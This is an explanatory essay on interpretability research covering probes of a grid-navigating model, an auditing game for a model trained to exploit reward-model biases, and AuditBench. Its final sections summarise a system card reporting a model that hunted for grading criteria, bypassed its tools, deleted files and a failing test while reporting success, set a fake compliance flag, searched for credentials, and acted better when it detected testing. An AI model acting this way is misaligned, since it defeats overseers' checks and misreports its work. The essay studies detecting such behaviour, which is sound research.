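$$s_{\text{goal}} = w\cdot h + ax + by + c$$

where $h$ is the list of activations and $x$ and $y$ are the coordinates. The term $w \cdot h$ is the same for every square, so the activations raise or lower the score across the whole grid at once. This gives the probe hardly any way to put the goal in different places in different grids, however simply the activations encode its position. A separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

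The neural network's maps correctly labelled 83–99% of goal squares, depending on grid size, but also labelled some neighbouring squares as the goal. The most likely goal square was on average less than two steps from the true one, even in the largest grids. The maps were less reliable about walls.

The accuracy of the maps fell from 75% to 60% after the model reasoned, while its next move became easier to decode. A second probe, which predicted up to ten moves at once, got the first move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. It rarely recovered longer plans, and the best version got the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases. The researchers conclude that reasoning shifts the activations from describing the grid to choosing the next action.

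The model's attention heads could still read the grid in the prompt, so the lower map accuracy doesn't mean that the information was lost. However, the lower accuracy makes a probe used just before the model acts a poorer guide to what the model is responding to.

### Comparing the moves with the map

Arghal and colleagues next calculated the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's actual moves. If a move was wrong on the true grid but right on the decoded map, the model might have been pursuing the goal with mistaken information.

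| Grid size | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 by 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 by 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map, and the map could account for 57.9% of the wrong moves. (The paper also gives an average of 83.9% for moves that were optimal on both grids. That can't be right as defined, because it is higher than the share that were optimal on the map alone.)

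The researchers see this as evidence that many mistakes came from the model's imprecise picture of the grid, not from failing to pursue the goal. However, if the model acted on the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better than they fit the true grid. They fit it slightly worse at every grid size, so some of the map's errors must come from the probe.

A wrong map can also match a wrong move by chance. If the goal is up and to the right in an open area, two of the four moves are optimal, while in a maze without loops only one is. The share of wrong moves that the map could account for fell from 88.4% in the grids with the fewest obstacles to 37.4% in the mazes without loops, a drop that chance matches would produce. Comparing the moves with maps decoded from other grids would show how much of the match is due to chance.

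The researchers got a better fit by allowing up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal. But allowing more positions gives each move more chances to be optimal, so this comparison needs the same control.

### Patching one layer or all of them

To test whether the model used the information, the researchers made pairs of 7-by-7 grids in which the agent or the goal was in a different position, so that the correct move differed. They then copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying a single layer's activations never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but copying all the layers at once did. In 144 control runs where both grids had the same correct move, copying activations left the model's move unchanged.

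The single-layer result may only mean that the other layers still carried the original position. The all-layer result is less informative than it sounds, because replacing every layer's activations for the whole grid is much like showing the model a different grid. According to the paper's main text, patching all layers worked only at the grid tokens or just before the answer, which excludes the tokens from which the researchers had decoded the maps. The appendix, however, describes patching all layers as always effective. So, as with most of AlphaZero's chess concepts, probes could read the maps but did not show that the model used them.

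### A blind search for a planted objective

Everyone in the grid experiment knew what the goal was. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a secret objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how the original model learned it:

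1. The model trained on artificial documents about some fifty biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a liking for film recommendations.
2. It learned to exploit most of these biases, first from example answers and then through reinforcement learning.
3. It trained against attempts to make it reveal what it was doing.

The developers left a few biases out of the second stage. A model that exploits those too has learned to do whatever it has read that reward models score highly, not just a fixed set of behaviors.

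*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. They searched without hindsight, but the objective was already affecting the model's behaviour. Its answers contained oddities, such as chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, and the teams had to discover what the oddities had in common.

One of the available tools was a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from a large set:

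$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how active that feature is. Training penalises active features, so most of the $f_i$ are zero for any given token. With $b = 0$, the activations (3, 2, 3) could be 3 times one feature's direction, (1, 0, 1), plus 1 times another's, (0, 2, 0). Researchers usually name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. Unlike with a probe, they don't have to list the concepts beforehand, but the names can mislead in the same way as the "coin" label in CoinRun.

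The number of successful teams does not show how much sparse autoencoders contributed, because there were other ways to find the objective. When Marks and colleagues had the model continue a description of an assistant that behaved strangely, 11.4% of the continuations revealed something about the biases. At that rate, 20 attempts would have about a 91% chance of producing at least one clue. They had also trained their autoencoder on the artificial documents, and anyone with those documents could have read about the biases directly.

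### Rebuilding the model

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B but replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Their model exploited even the five biases they had left out of this stage. It also resisted questioning better than the original, and its confession rate fell to nearly zero.

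They then used an autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents. They summed each feature's activity at the start of the model's answers and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these was active when the model recommended films, encouraged users to vote or added needless decimal places. It was also active on the documents describing the biases, which suggests that the model had linked its odd behaviors to the information about reward models in its training documents.

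This is a promising lead, but the researchers already knew the objective. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an investigator who relied on its usual meaning might have ignored it. The researchers are unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team. They also don't report suppressing the feature to test whether it helped cause the habits.

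### The same investigator with different tools

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator that could question the original model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. The investigator found the hidden objective 13% of the time under realistic conditions. An AI investigator can repeat an audit many times with different tools, so researchers can measure what each tool adds.

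Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues did this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including a bias against AI regulation and a habit of faking solutions to programming problems. The investigator questioned each model, then submitted ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

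| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model prompts the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering the target with an "honesty" vector | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work without looking inside the model. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they did help with one model, which had a bias against AI regulation. Using ordinary conversation alone, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs. With an autoencoder, it noticed features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those subjects, and found the bias in 8 of 16 runs. Two of the prompting tools did better, with 15 of 16 runs each.

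A relevant feature did not always lead the investigator to the behaviour. In models that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests. This feature indicated the subject but not what the model was doing wrong, so the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the faking.

The comparison depends on how well the investigator, a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, used each tool. A person might have learned more from the same features. The target models also learned their behaviours by imitation or from documents, not from reward. The researchers warn that such narrow training may leave clearer traces inside a model than a strategy that develops gradually would.

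### Strategies that nobody planted

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, describes how the company used a sparse autoencoder during ordinary development to monitor samples from the model's reinforcement learning. The company chose features related to worrying concepts, such as deception and reward hacking, and flagged a transcript if one of these features was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Automated checks then removed innocent cases, such as fiction about deception, and people read the most worrying of the rest.

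In one flagged transcript, the model searched the computer's files for how its task would be scored and found the grading criteria. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active during the search. In another transcript, the model could not finish a task with the tools it was given, so it opened the computer's application finder and used it to run commands directly.

In these cases, the internal signal drew attention to behaviour that had already happened and was also visible in the commands the model had issued. Anthropic's account of the monitoring includes no comparison with a search of the text alone, so it is unclear how many of these episodes reviewers would otherwise have missed. The monitoring can still help reviewers choose which of many transcripts to read.

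Anthropic observed the destructive actions before it looked inside the network for their causes. Early versions of the model sometimes deleted files or overwrote other people's work without permission. Anthropic restarted the transcripts just before the destructive step and added steering vectors. Vectors for calm, positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, while vectors for frustration or caution made the model deliberate more and act destructively less often. In unedited transcripts, the positive vectors were also more active than usual, on average, just before destructive actions, but Anthropic doesn't report using this difference to predict individual cases.

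One of the steering experiments shows why a feature's name does not reliably predict its effects. In one session, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Suppressing the feature stopped the search, and the model tried ordinary methods instead. Amplifying it also reduced such searches, because the model more often refused them as dangerous. Knowing only that the feature was active would not have been enough to tell whether it was promoting the search or inhibiting it.

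Anthropic also had trouble explaining internally why some bad behaviours grew during training. It sometimes found a likely cause by searching the training data for phrases or commands typical of the behaviour.

Editing a model's internals can also reveal behaviour that ordinary tests understate. When Anthropic suppressed vectors associated with recognising a test, the model became moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse. Suppressing random vectors had a smaller effect or no statistically significant effect. The model may behave better when it detects a test, which would make behavioural testing less reliable. But the same vectors might also represent general caution, in which case suppressing them would make the model more cooperative with misuse whether or not it thought it was being tested.

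The example closest to a proxy goal concerns graders. Anthropic told the model to complete a task without using macros, small programs that automate steps. The model used macros anyway and set an unused variable in its script, "No_macro_used", to "True". In another task, it had to fix five failing tests without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion.

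The model wrote nothing about grading in either case. Anthropic examined its activations with an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. For the unused variable, the descriptions mentioned signalling compliance to possible checkers. For the deleted file, the descriptions at about 10% of the tokens mentioned a grader. This suggests a proxy such as "satisfy whatever checks the work", which would earn the same reward as doing the work properly whenever the checks are good enough.

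The evidence has weaknesses. Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can invent details, and it found no autoencoder feature for graders, although it did find one for knowingly breaking rules. The instructions for the second task said that most of the reward came from making the failing tests pass, so thoughts of grading would not be surprising. Anthropic doesn't state whether it noticed the behaviour or the internal signs first, and it did not test whether thoughts of grading affected what the model did. To test this, researchers could suppress the activity the verbalizer links to grading, just before the model deletes the file, and see whether the model repairs the broken test instead.
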